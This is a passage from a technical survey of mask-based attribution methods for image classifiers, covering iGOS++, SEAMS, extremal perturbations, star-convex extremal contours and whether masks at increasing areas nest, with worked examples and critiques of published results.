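$$\sum_u e^{-\nabla x(u)^2/\sigma^2}\,\|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta$$

The exponential is 1 where neighbouring pixels have the same colour, so a change in the mask carries the full penalty there, but it is close to 0 where the colour changes sharply, so the mask can change almost freely. The penalty therefore discourages scattered specks within a uniform part of an object and helps masks follow edges in the photograph. A neat outline around an object partly reflects this penalty and is not in itself evidence that the classifier used that outline.

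According to *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, iGOS++ raised the insertion score from 66% to 73% at a resolution of 7 by 7, and from 59% to 72% at 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. The larger gain at fine resolutions fits the diagnosis that adversarial masks were the problem there. However, some of the gain is expected because iGOS++ optimises a quantity very close to the insertion score.

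The most convincing result for iGOS++ came from a classifier trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. Some of the masks selected printed characters in the corner of the image. When the network was shown only a character and a blurred chest, it still predicted COVID-19. Classifiers generalised much better after the researchers removed the characters from the data. Grad-CAM had only vaguely highlighted the chest, because its grid was too coarse to single out a character.

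### Keeping the output where it was

SEAMS, which Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, introduced, returns to preservation. It looks for a small region that keeps a chosen output of the network close to its original value. The output $g$ can be a class probability, or it can be internal features, such as the list of numbers that summarises the picture before the final classification. The loss is

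$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\,\big\|g(A(\tilde{x})) - g(x)\big\|^2 + \lambda_\alpha\,\alpha$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the masked picture, $A$ is a random crop, rotation, flip or change of colour, and $\alpha$ is a budget for the preserved area. Because the loss penalises any difference, a mask gains nothing by pushing the score above its original value. In the four-region example, keeping A, B and C gives 0.95, while the whole picture gives 0.90. A plain preservation objective treats the extra 0.05 as a benefit and SEAMS treats it as an error.

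The mask has one value per pixel. SEAMS makes the raw values positive, rescales them so that their average equals $\alpha$, and caps them at 1. The preserved area therefore never exceeds $\alpha$, and raising one pixel's value lowers the others. Most values end up close to 0 or 1. The optimiser adjusts $\alpha$ along with the mask, starting from 0.25.

SEAMS replaces hidden pixels with a mixture of heavy blur and a distorted copy of the same picture. It rotates, stretches and recolours the copy differently at every step, so a faint pattern that depended on one exact replacement would stop working at the next. For their main comparisons, Trędowicz and colleagues run the optimisation three times and take the median value at each pixel, so a pixel gets a high value only if at least two runs gave it one.

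The choice of $g$ changes the region considerably. For ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, the average budget over ten pictures was 1.2% of the image when SEAMS preserved the class probability and 2.8% when it preserved the summary features. In a photograph of a sundae, a small vision transformer gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The mask for "ice cream" selected the white scoop, the mask for "chocolate sauce" selected the brown sauce, and the mask for the summary features covered both. Preserving internal features is therefore a poor way to rank regions by their importance to one class.

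Most comparisons with other methods use vision transformers. With ViT-B/16, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by noisy interpolation from the visible ones. The class probability averaged 74% with SEAMS, 43% with iGOS++ and 56% with the best of the other methods. When they removed the most important pixels first, however, iGOS++ reduced the average probability to 27% and SEAMS only to 40%. SEAMS is better at finding a region that is sufficient for the class, and iGOS++ at finding one that is necessary for it. The tests on convolutional networks include fewer other methods. When ConvNeXt-Tiny was given only the top 10% of pixels in 100 ImageNet pictures, the class probability averaged 68% with SEAMS and 47% with Integrated Gradients. Another test used pictures of infants' retinas and a larger ConvNeXt, and removed the least important pixels first. SEAMS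 scored 65.9 and the best gradient method 62.8, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Trędowicz and colleagues also tested for signs that the masks were adversarial. Five runs with different random seeds on ConvNeXt-Tiny produced class-probability masks with an average correlation of 0.84. Masks for ConvNeXt-Tiny and a small transformer had a correlation of only 0.27, so masks differed much more between networks than between runs. They still had some effect on the other network. With the top 10% of pixels, the transformer's masks gave a probability of 54% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, against 59% on the transformer itself. The 54% is about 10 percentage points above the 44% that a random scatter of pixels reached on ConvNeXt-Tiny, afigure that is high partly because interpolation can rebuild much of a picture from evenly spread pixels.

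Changing the replacement had a much larger effect. Over ten pictures, the small transformer's class probability for the masked image averaged 0.93 when the pixels outside the selection were blurred and 0.68 when they were replaced with grey. For a picture of a coucal, a kind of bird, it fell from 1.00 to 0.26. Trędowicz and colleagues attribute the difference to the broad colours and shapes that blur leaves behind, and describe the selected regions as sufficient only together with the replacement used in the search.

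SEAMS is also slow, taking 49 seconds per picture in the main comparison, while iGOS++ takes about 22. Cutting the run from 500 steps to 50 reduces the time to 5 seconds and raises the score in the test with the top 10% of pixels from 73% to 80% on 100 pictures. Longer optimisation leaves fewer pixels with a useful value, so the mask ranks too few pixels for the test.

### The price of a region

All of these losses penalise mask area, and the right weight for the penalty isn't known in advance. In the four-region example, with a preservation objective and a penalty of $\lambda$ for each region kept, a set $S$ scores $f_S - \lambda|S|$. Sets of the same size have the same penalty, so only the set with the highest $f_S$ at each size can be optimal.

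| $\lambda$ | Nothing | A | BC | ABC | ABCD | Best set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.50 | ABC |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | BC |
| 0.45 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.40 | −0.90 | Nothing |

Adding A to B and C raises the score by 0.15, so keeping all three is best when $\lambda$ is below 0.15. Keeping only B and C is better than keeping nothing when $0.80 - 2\lambda$ is positive, so BC is the best choice for $\lambda$ between 0.15 and 0.40. Above 0.40, it is best to keep nothing.

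Region A is never the unique best choice, although it is the best single region. Its penalised score is $0.40 - \lambda$, and BC's is exactly twice that, so BC scores higher whenever A's score is positive. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.39 to 0.41 changes the answer from two regions to none. In general, a penalty can single out a size only if its best score before the penalty lies above every straight line joining the best score of a smaller size to that of a larger one. Trying more values of $\lambda$ can't recover the sizes that fail this condition.

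The right range of penalties also changes from picture to picture. If every score in the example were half as large, the order of the sets would be the same, but BC would be selected only for penalties between 0.075 and 0.20. A penalty of 0.25 would select BC in the original picture and nothing in the one with halved scores. SEAMS has a similar problem when it preserves a class probability. For a class with a probability of 0.1, a mask that removes the class completely adds at most 0.1², or 0.01, to the loss. With $\lambda_\alpha = 2$, the setting in the paper, any budget above 0.5% of the picture adds more than that.

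The right penalty also depends on the mask's resolution and the optimiser. When Fong and Vedaldi applied masks to the internal layers of the VGG-16 network, they used a size penalty of 0.00005 per cell on a 112 by 112 grid and 0.01 on a 7 by 7 grid, a 200-fold difference. Qi and colleagues found that multiplying both penalties by 100 raised the insertion score of I-GOS from 0.542 to 0.570 on VGG19, but lowered that of Fong and Vedaldi's method from 0.534 to 0.521. The two methods minimise the same loss, so a penalty tuned for one optimiser may be wrong for another. Fong and colleagues later avoided having to choose a penalty by fixing the preserved area before the search.

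## Fixing the area that the mask preserves

With the preserved area fixed, the search is only for the mask with the highest target score. Fong and colleagues argue that there is no clear way to compare masks found with different penalty weights, because score, area and smoothness have no common unit. Masks of equal area can be compared by score alone.

In the four-region example, this search returns A when the mask may keep one region, BC when it may keep two, and ABC when it may keep three. It therefore finds A, which no penalty could single out.

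### The best mask at each area

Let $\hat{x}_m$ be the picture under the mask $m$, $N$ the number of pixels, and $\mathcal{M}$ a family of sufficiently smooth masks. For a preserved area $a$, the search looks for

$$m_a = \underset{m \in \mathcal{M},\;\; \sum_u m(u) = aN}{\arg\max}\; f(\hat{x}_m)$$

This is a preservation objective. The deletion version uses the same search but minimises $f(\hat{x}_{1-m})$, the score with the selected region hidden. A hybrid version maximises $f(\hat{x}_m) - f(\hat{x}_{1-m})$.

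A researcher who wants one region instead of a series has to decide what score $f_0$ is high enough. The answer is then the smallest area whose best mask reaches it:

$$a^* = \min\{a : f(\hat{x}_{m_a}) \ge f_0\}$$

Fong and colleagues call this mask an extremal perturbation, though they also use the name for the best mask at any fixed area. In their experiments, $f_0$ is the logit of the true class on the whole picture. In the four-region example, the same rule gives $f_0 = 0.90$, and the resulting mask preserves ABC, which scores 0.95. Similarly, in a photograph of a porcupine, a preserved region of about 15% of the picture scored higher than the whole picture. Hiding a region of about 20% lowered the score roughly as far as blurring the whole picture.

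The definition also allows a lower threshold, such as half the original logit, but logits have no fixed zero. Half of a logit of 5 is a fall of 2.5. If a network adds 10 to every logit, its probabilities stay the same, but half of 15 is a fall of 7.5. It is safer to measure from the fully hidden picture, $\hat{x}_0$:

$$\frac{f(\hat{x}_m) - f(\hat{x}_0)}{f(x) - f(\hat{x}_0)}$$

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi use this fraction when they plot scores against area in *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”*. Neither threshold accounts for the scores of rival classes. A region can reach the original logit for "dog" while "tennis ball" scores higher, so an extremal mask may not preserve the classifier's label.

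### Holding a mask to its area

Fixing the average of the mask values isn't enough, because a faint mask over the whole picture can have the right average. The rescaling step that Trędowicz and colleagues use in SEAMS would allow such a mask if nothing else in the method discouraged it. One could count the pixels close to 1, but that requires another setting to define "close". Fong and colleagues sort the mask values instead, and compare the sorted list with the list that a perfect mask would give:

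$$R_a(m) = \big\|\,\mathrm{sort}(m) - r_a\,\big\|^2, \qquad r_a = (\underbrace{0,\dots,0}_{(1-a)N},\,\underbrace{1,\dots,1}_{aN})$$

If an image has five pixels and the target area is 40%, two pixels should stay. The mask (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7), sorted in ascending order, is (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9), and the target list is (0, 0, 0, 1, 1). The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which add up to 0.51.

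| Mask | Average value | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Any two pixels at 1, the others at 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.1, 0.7) | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Any three pixels at 1, the others at 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| All five pixels at 0.4 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Of the four masks, the uniform one has the largest penalty, even though its average is exactly right. The penalty therefore pushes the mask towards zeros and ones as well as towards the right area.

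The values in a sorted list have useful derivatives but the positions don't, so the software computes the gradient on the sorted values and returns each component to the pixel it came from. In the example, the pixel at 0.6 is third in the list, so its target is 0 and it gets the strongest push downwards. The pixel at 0.7 gets a push upwards. If the score term raises the 0.6 pixel above the 0.7 pixel, they exchange targets, and the penalty starts to push up the pixel it was pushing down. The penalty thus controls how many pixels stay, and the score term determines which ones. Exchanges become harder as the mask becomes more binary, because the pixels then have to pass through the middle of the range, where the penalty is high, so a heavy penalty weight could lock in an early choice of pixels.

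The full objective, $f(\hat{x}_m) - \lambda R_a(m)$, again includes a weight, $\lambda$. Fong and colleagues set it as high as the computer's arithmetic allows, so that the mask comes very close to the required area. They expect the exact value of $\lambda$ to have little influence on the mask, unlike the weight on an ordinary area penalty.

The penalty works on any list of values, and Fong and colleagues also applied it to channels, the separate feature maps inside a network. They chose a middle layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels, multiplied each channel by one mask value, and searched for masks of 21 sizes, from 1 channel to all 528. In their examples, reaching the full logit took 1 channel for a golden retriever and 100 for a fireboat. To show what the selected channels respond to, they generated images that strongly activate them. They also averaged the masks over all validation pictures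 of a class to find the channels that matter most for that class.

### Smooth masks that still reach 0 and 1

The area penalty would accept a scatter of single pixels, which is the kind of mask most likely to act as an adversarial perturbation. To exclude such masks, the method adjusts a coarse grid of values $\bar{m}$ and spreads each value over nearby pixels with a kernel $k$, a fixed pattern that is 1 at its centre and fades outwards. An ordinary convolution would take a weighted average of the neighbouring values. Averaging lowers the peaks, however, so the mask could no longer be close to binary. Max-convolution takes the largest contribution instead:

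$$m(u) = \max_v\; k(u-v)\,\bar{m}(v)$$

Suppose the kernel is 1 at the centre, 0.5 one step away and 0 beyond. A single 1 in the row (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) becomes (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0) under ordinary smoothing and (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0) under max-convolution. Both results fall off gradually, but only max-convolution keeps the central pixel at 1.

Fong and colleagues prove two properties of the smoothed mask. Its value at a pixel is never lower than the original value there, because the kernel is 1 at distance zero. It also never changes faster from pixel to pixel than the kernel does. When pixel $u$ has a larger mask value than pixel $u'$, the grid cell $v$ that produced $m(u)$ also contributes $k(u'-v)\,\bar{m}(v)$ at $u'$, so $m(u')$ is at least that large. The difference between $m(u)$ and $m(u')$ is therefore at most the difference between $k(u-v)$ and $k(u'-v)$.

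With an exact maximum, only one grid cell would receive a gradient for each pixel. The method therefore uses a smooth maximum, an average that gives large values much more weight:

$$\mathrm{smax}_T(z) = \frac{\sum_i z_i\,e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_i e^{z_i/T}}$$

The smooth maximum approaches the true maximum as $T$ falls to 0 and the ordinary average as $T$ grows. At $T = 1/20$, the value used in the paper, the smooth maximum of 1 and 0.9 is about 0.99. The approximation is worse for small values, and a single 0.1 among 80 zeros gives a result below 0.01. The two proven properties therefore hold only approximately for the masks that the method computes.

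The area penalty also can't reach zero with soft edges, since every edge contains values between 0 and 1. A shorter boundary has fewer of these values, so the penalty favours compact masks even without a separate smoothness term.

### Settings in the paper and in the released code

Fong and colleagues used VGG16 and ImageNet validation images for most of their visual examples. The optimiser starts with a mask that preserves the whole image. They describe a kernel that is flat in the middle and then decays, but the printed formula lacks a minus sign, so its kernel would grow outwards. Facebook's *Source code for torchray.attribution.extremal_perturbation* uses a decaying kernel, and the code differs from the paper in several other ways.

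| Setting | Paper | Default in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved areas | 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% | 10% |
| Optimisation steps | 1,600 | 800 |
| Penalty weight | 300, doubled after one third and two thirds of the steps | 300, growing by 0.35% a step to about 4,900 |
| Squared differences in the penalty | Added up | Averaged |

The last row matters most for reimplementing the method. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a weight of 300 on the sum is about 50,000 times as strong as the same weight on the average.

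The code also measures area on a mask that extends beyond the picture. With the default grid spacing of 7 pixels and kernel size of 21, the full mask for a 224-pixel picture is 260 pixels wide, and the code cuts off the margin before applying the mask. Ten per cent of the full mask is 6,760 pixels, or about 13.5% of the picture if the selected region lies well inside it. A researcher who compares methods at equal area should therefore measure the mask after the margin has been cut off.

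The program mirrors the masked picture at every other step to further guard against adversarial masks. It can also use the target logit minus the highest other logit as the score, which deals with the problem of rivals described above. When a user asks for several areas, the program optimises each mask separately, and no term in the objective encourages the masks to overlap.

On the same pictures, the new masks more often picked out separate objects of one class, where Fong and Vedaldi's penalised masks formed a single connected patch. Some of the older masks were speckled or missed the object completely. The comparison is only suggestive, because the older masks were made for GoogLeNet and the new ones for VGG16.

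### Whether a smaller mask could reach the same score

Fong and colleagues conclude from $a^*$ that any mask with a smaller area scores below $f_0$. If so, a single mask describes the classifier's response to a whole family of masks. Running the classifier on the masked picture shows whether the mask found by the search reaches $f_0$. But the search cannot show that all smaller masks fail, because gradient descent may have missed a better one. If it finds only a poor mask at 10%, the method reports 20% even though 10% would have been enough. The reported area is therefore an upper limit on the true $a^*$ within the smooth family.

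Theoretical results suggest that no fast search could do much better in general. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) studies how hard it is to find the smallest set of inputs that determines a function's output with a given probability, when the function has $d$ yes-or-no inputs. It proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, for any $\alpha > 0$, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) has a similar result for neural networks that set negative responses to zero. When the hidden inputs are given a fixed replacement, guaranteeing a set within a factor of $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ of the smallest is NP-hard, where $n$ is the number of inputs.

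Both theorems concern the worst case, where the inputs can be chosen freely. An ordinary photograph may be much easier, and smooth masks are a much smaller family, so neither theorem shows that a particular extremal mask is far from the best. Practical evidence is also limited. The direct search over a 7 by 7 grid clearly outperformed I-GOS, which shows that a gradient search can miss good masks, but I-GOS is a different optimiser with a different objective.

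The claim also covers only smooth masks. Allowing more masks can lower the smallest sufficient area but can't raise it. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) describes sets of pixels that are enough for a class probability of 0.9 on ImageNet pictures, although a person can't make sense of them. In a random sample of 1,000 validation pictures, these pixels were concentrated along the borders, away from where the object usually is. A smooth mask can't select pixels scattered like this. With the kernel in the released code, every fully preserved grid point also preserves a disc about 21 pixels wide, so a mask that preserves something thin, such as the leg of a daddy longlegs, includes a strip of background. Smooth masks exclude scattered pixels by design, which makes the masks easier to read. But the evidence doesn't support a claim such as "the classifier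 needs at least 20% of this picture" unless it adds "in smooth regions, with this blur".

The spacing of the areas adds a further uncertainty. The supplement prints the chosen areas for the first pictures in the ImageNet validation set. Among 58 of them, the distribution was:

| Smallest area that reached the original logit | Pictures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3 |
| 10% | 17 |
| 20% | 27 |
| 40% | 9 |
| 60% | 1 |
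| 80% | 1 |

Nearly half the pictures have an area of 20%, but a picture that needed only 11% would get the same value. An area between two failed sizes might also have worked, because the best score can fall as area increases. Such reversals seem rare, since Fong and colleagues found none below $a^*$ in 98.45% of validation pictures at the areas they tried. Running the search again at 12, 14, 16 and 18% would locate the crossing more closely, but would require four more masks.

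### One outline instead of a grid of values

Smoothing restricts a dense mask only locally, so the mask can still break up into several pieces. Some newer work builds more structure into the mask. In *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025), Byra and Skibbe generate masks with an implicit network, a small network that turns a point's coordinates into the mask's value there. In *Extremal Contours* (2025), Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues say that this improves continuity but doesn't control the shape. They replace the mask with a single closed outline around a movable centre.

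The outline is star-convex, which means that a straight line from the centre to any point inside never leaves the region. Its radius in the direction $\theta$ is

$$\hat{r}(\theta) = r_0 + s\,\tanh\!\Big(\mathrm{Re}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,e^{ik\theta}\Big)$$

Here $r_0$ is a base radius, and the sum is a Fourier series in which term $k$ adds $k$ bulges around the circle. The factor $s$ keeps the radius between 0.1 and 1, on a scale where the picture is 2 units wide. The search starts from a circle with $r_0 = 0.5$, for which $s$ is 0.4. If only $w_2$ is then set to 1, the radius is about 0.80 to the left and right and 0.20 above and below, so the shape has a narrow waist. With $K = 5$, the value in most of the experiments, the outline has 13 adjustable numbers, compared with 1,024 in the released dense mask for a 224-pixel picture. The 13 are made up of two for the centre, one for the base radius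 and ten for the series.

A pixel $p$ at distance $\rho_p$ and angle $\theta_p$ from the centre gets the mask value

$$m(p) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\tau\,[\rho_p - \hat{r}(\theta_p)]\big)}$$

(The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would hide the inside of the outline.) The sharpness $\tau$ rises from 1 to 100 during the search. At first the edge is so soft that pixels far from the outline influence the gradient, which lets the whole shape move across the picture. By the end the mask is nearly binary. Another penalty, $\sum_k k^2|w_k|^2$, discourages rapid wiggles in the outline.

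The loss favors outlines for which the network's internal features stay close to those of the original image when only the outlined region is shown, and far from them when that region is hidden. Because it doesn't use a class score, it is poorly suited to finding the evidence for one class, like the feature version of SEAMS.

The default version doesn't fix the area either. It multiplies the area by a weight that the program adjusts as it runs:

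$$\lambda_a = \min\!\Big(5,\; \frac{1}{1-\cos(e_o, e_p)}\Big)$$

where $e_o$ and $e_p$ are the features of the original and of the preserved region, and their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. At a cosine of 0 the weight is 1, and from 0.8 upwards it stays at 5. Enlarging the region by one percentage point of the picture must then improve the rest of the loss by at least 0.05 to be worthwhile. This is still a price on area, though it adapts to each picture. For a fixed area $a$, Karimzadeh and colleagues penalise the distance from $a$ instead. They tried this at targets from 10 to 70%, which produced a series of outlines that look like the height lines on a map.

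The paper compared the default outlines with dense extremal masks on 100 ImageNet pictures with one object each and 100 pictures from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The networks were ResNet-50 and DINO, a vision transformer trained without class labels. In the table, the first measure is the share of the attribution that falls on the human-marked object. Faithfulness is a correlation between the attribution and the change in the prediction when pixels are removed. The paper doesn't list mask areas, but it reports a sparseness score, the Gini index, which equals 1 minus the preserved area for a mask of zeros and ones. The last column uses that relation to estimate the preserved area, which is only a rough guide for the dense masks because they have softer edges. Each cell gives the dense mask first and the outline second.

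| Network and pictures | Share on the marked object | Faithfulness | Area implied by sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.806 / 0.779 | 0.091 / 0.050 | 9% / 15% |
| ResNet-50, COCO | 0.514 / 0.602 | Not reported | 9% / 16% |
| DINO, ImageNet | 0.758 / 0.814 | −0.052 / 0.045 | 9% / 10% |
| DINO, COCO | 0.538 / 0.652 | Not reported | 9% / 11% |

Karimzadeh and colleagues conclude that outlines match the fidelity of dense masks on ImageNet classifiers. But with ResNet-50, dense masks did better on all five reported measures, including faithfulness. The 95% intervals for faithfulness overlap widely (0.029 to 0.153 for dense masks and −0.022 to 0.122 for outlines), so a sample of 100 pictures is too small to establish either a difference or a match. The DINO results are harder to interpret because the paper's appendix gives different figures for the same comparison, 0.010 for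 dense masks and −0.033 for outlines. The appendix figures reverse the order of the two methods and contradict the claim that outlines keep a positive correlation on DINO.

The outlines do better than the dense masks at covering marked objects in three of the four rows. Rounded, connected shapes suit that measure, which depends on how well a mask matches the objects people marked, whether or not the classifier used the whole object. With ResNet-50, the outlines also seem to cover more than 1.5 times the area of the dense masks, so the results don't show which method finds the smaller region for a given score. A fair test would fix both methods at the same area and compare the target scores.

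To test run-to-run consistency, Karimzadeh and colleagues started the search from nine centres spread across the picture. All nine outlines ended on the same object, with small differences at the edges. The team didn't repeat the test with dense masks, so no direct comparison supports the claim of *improved* consistency. Some stability is also built in, because 13 numbers can't produce as many different masks as 1,024 can. On a picture with several sufficient regions, an outline that always returned to the same one would look reliable but miss the others.

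Using fewer values doesn't save time, presumably because each step still has to run the whole classifier. On the same graphics card, outlines took an average of 8.6 seconds per picture and dense masks took 6.1.

A star-convex region can't have a hole or a deep notch. It can't follow the shape of a curled snake, or join two separate pieces of evidence without including what lies between them. In the four-region example, suppose B and C are at opposite ends of the picture with A in the middle. A single outline could contain A alone or all of A, B and C, but not B and C without A, although BC is the best pair. The outline would make A look like part of the evidence, even though the classifier does well without it.

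To cover separate objects, Karimzadeh and colleagues optimise several outlines together and give each pixel the highest value from any of them. In examples with two and four outlines, the outlines often settled on different objects. But the researcher must choose the number of outlines beforehand, and outlines that start in exactly the same place receive the same gradient and never separate. Elongated objects remain difficult even with several outlines, and four outlines failed to cover the main objects in one example. Karimzadeh and colleagues also report that dense masks do better for fine-grained classes, where the evidence may be a small marking that a rounded region can't isolate.

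## Reading how the chosen regions change as the preserved area grows

An extremal mask selects the regions of an image to keep at one preserved area. Repeating the search at 5%, 10%, 20% and so on may also rank the regions by importance, with the most important appearing first, but only if each larger mask contains the smaller ones.

### Sweeping the area

A sweep takes a list of areas and runs a separate search for each. For every finished mask, the researcher records the area it actually preserves, the target score with only that region visible, and preferably the score with that region hidden. The scores are then ready to plot against area. Fong and colleagues cap their rescaled scores at 1.25, where 1 is the score of the whole picture. (Their printed formula takes the larger of the score and 1.25, but a cap needs the smaller.)

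In the four-region example, the best scores for one to four regions are 0.40, 0.80, 0.95 and 0.90. The best single region is A and the best pair is BC, so the first rise, of 0.40, comes from replacing A with B and C, not from adding a second region to A. The curve doesn't show which regions were chosen, so a sweep has to compare masks as well as scores.

For VGG16, Fong and colleagues found that masks preserving 5% of the image picked out distinctive parts, such as the fret board of a banjo or the tusk of an elephant, while masks preserving 20% covered the objects more completely. When an image contained several objects of the class, larger masks tended to include more of them. The supplement shows this progression for the first 50 ImageNet validation images, so readers can check the pattern on examples that weren't hand-picked.

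Part of a picture can score higher than the whole, as about 15% of the porcupine photograph did. This can happen because the search picks the best of many regions, while the whole picture also includes areas that lower the logit, like region D in the example. The blur around the chosen region might also add something the network responds to. Repeating the sweep with a replacement other than blur would help separate these explanations.

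Fong and colleagues describe a sweep as revealing the image "in order of decreasing importance". But because they optimise each mask separately, the 20% mask may not contain the 10% mask. This matters when someone combines the masks into a single attribution map. To test whether a map's highest point falls on the right object, Fong and colleagues added up the binary masks for 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% and smoothed the total. If the masks nest, this sum ranks pixels by the area at which they first appear. In the four-region example, however, A, B and C each belong to three of the four best sets and D to one. The sum therefore ties A, B and C, and doesn't show that A is the best single region or that BC is the best pair.

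The summed maps located the object in 88.0% of cases for VGG16 on the PASCAL VOC photographs, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM. The test uses only each map's highest point, so a map could score well even if most of its ranking were wrong.

*Logic Rule Guided Attribution with Dynamic Ablation* (An, Lai and Han, 2022) adds up masks in a similar way. Its search keeps the picture visible inside four circles and moves the circles at random. Whenever the classifier still gives the original label, the search accepts the new positions and reduces the circles' total area by 5%. Because the circles move as they shrink, a smaller mask can include pixels that a larger one left out.

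### A rising score doesn't make the masks nest

Score monotonicity means that the best score never falls as the area grows:

$$a_1 \le a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; f(\hat{x}_{m_{a_1}}) \le f(\hat{x}_{m_{a_2}})$$

Fong and colleagues found that this held below $a^*$, the smallest sufficient area, for 98.45% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

The restriction to areas below $a^*$ matters. A 100% mask preserves the whole picture, so if a smaller region scores higher, the score must fall somewhere as the area grows to 100%. The porcupine photograph therefore violates score monotonicity over the full range, although it may well be among the 98.45%.

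Many pictures also had little chance to fail the test. If it used the six areas listed in the paper, a picture with an $a^*$ of 5% has no smaller area and one with an $a^*$ of 10% has only one, so neither allows a comparison. Such pictures make up 20 of the 58 counted earlier from the supplement. Another 27 allow a single comparison, between 5% and 10%. If the full validation set has similar proportions, about 2.4% of the pictures that could fail did so. Reversals still look rare, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figure suggests.

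It isn't very surprising that the score rarely falls as the mask grows, because a larger mask only has to add some part of the image that doesn't lower the score. If the search allowed masks of *at most* a given area, the best score could never fall for any classifier, because each larger limit would still allow all the smaller masks.

None of this shows whether the masks contain one another. A 5% mask in one corner and a 10% mask in the opposite corner would pass the test if the second scored higher. The property that a ranking needs is nestedness, which Møller and colleagues define through the best set of regions at each size $n$:

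$$T_n^* = \underset{|T| = n}{\arg\max}\; f_T, \qquad T_n^* \subset T_{n+1}^* \;\text{ for every } n$$

Here $f_T$ is the target score when only the regions in $T$ are visible. The definition assumes that each size has a single best set. Møller and colleagues call this property "monotonicity", which could be mistaken for a rising score. Kelly and Chockler use the word in a third sense when they say that image classifiers are not monotonic, meaning that adding pixels to a sufficient region can change the label, as in their ladybug picture.

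Neither score monotonicity nor nestedness implies the other. If we remove region D from the four-region table, adding a region never lowers the score of any set, yet the best sets are A, BC and ABC, which don't nest. Now suppose three regions contribute 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1, and the score is their sum. The best sets nest, but adding the third region lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.8.

The second example is a case of additive importance, which always produces nested sets. Suppose that each region $i$ adds a fixed amount $w_i$ whatever else is visible:

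$$f_T = c + \sum_{i \in T} w_i$$

If a set of $n$ regions leaves out a region with a larger $w_i$ than one it includes, swapping the two raises the score. The best set of size $n$ therefore consists of the $n$ regions with the largest contributions, and the best set of size $n+1$ adds the next one. (With ties, one can choose the sets so that they nest.)

The same holds if the score is any strictly increasing function of such a sum. For example, a probability whose log-odds are additive gives nested sets even though the probability itself is not additive. Additivity can also be approximate. If a sum predicts every $f_T$ to within $\epsilon$, the top $n$ regions are certain to be the best set of size $n$ when the $n$th largest contribution exceeds the next by more than $2\epsilon$. Small interactions can change the best set when regions have nearly equal contributions.

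### When a region enters, leaves and returns

B and C interact strongly in the four-region example, and the best sets no longer nest. The table compares them with two complete orders.

| Regions kept | Best set | Order B, C, A, D | Order A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 0.40 | B: 0.20 | A: 0.40 |
| 2 | BC: 0.80 | BC: 0.80 | AB: 0.50 |
| 3 | ABC: 0.95 | ABC: 0.95 | ABC: 0.95 |
| 4 | ABCD: 0.90 | ABCD: 0.90 | ABCD: 0.90 |
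| Average | 0.7625 | 0.7125 | 0.6875 |

The mask includes region A when it may keep one region, drops it at two, and includes it again at three. No single order reaches the average of 0.7625, because an order that begins with A can't have B and C as its first two regions. The best of the 24 possible orders is B, C, A, D, with an average of 0.7125. The 0.05 difference comes entirely from the first step, and this order ranks A third even though A is the best single region.

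Which regions matter most therefore depends on the question. If the classifier can be shown only one region, A is the best choice, but the smallest region that scores at least 0.7 is BC, which does not include A.

Møller and colleagues accept that nestedness is "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". Their own method, which learns to output one order, can run without it. They prove that when the best sets nest, the order with the highest average score also gives the best set at every size. They also argue that anyone who presents a single attribution map implicitly assumes nestedness, since otherwise each size would need its own map. This claim is slightly too strong, because a researcher can present B, C, A, D as the best compromise among orders without believing that B is the best single region. But a reader who takes the top 10% of a map as the best 10% of the image does need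 nestedness to hold.

### Several regions that are each enough

A real classifier could behave like the example if it can recognise an object in more than one way, and if the way that works best at one size of preserved area is not the best at another. Much evidence supports the first condition.

In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) search for several sufficient regions that don't overlap, which they call sufficient input subsets. The score must reach a threshold $\tau$ when only one subset is visible, and no smaller part of that subset may reach $\tau$ on its own. When all the subsets are hidden, the rest of the image must score below $\tau$.

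The procedure starts from the whole image and repeatedly hides the region whose removal leaves the highest score, until nothing is visible. It then restores regions, beginning with the last one hidden, until the score reaches the threshold. It sets this subset aside and repeats the search on the remaining regions. With a threshold of 0.35 in the four-region example, the search hides D, then A, then C, then B. Restoring B gives 0.20 and restoring C gives 0.80, so BC is the first subset. Of the remaining regions, A alone scores 0.40 and becomes the second subset. D alone scores 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the search ends. The two sufficient subsets it finds, BC and A, are the same sets that the sweep switches between as the preserved area grows.

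The procedure guarantees slightly less than the definition requires. Hiding any one region of a subset lowers the score below the threshold, but hiding several at once might not. The procedure is also slow, because each step tries every region that is still visible. One pass over a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit takes about 308,000 runs of the classifier, and a 224 by 224 photograph would take more than a billion.

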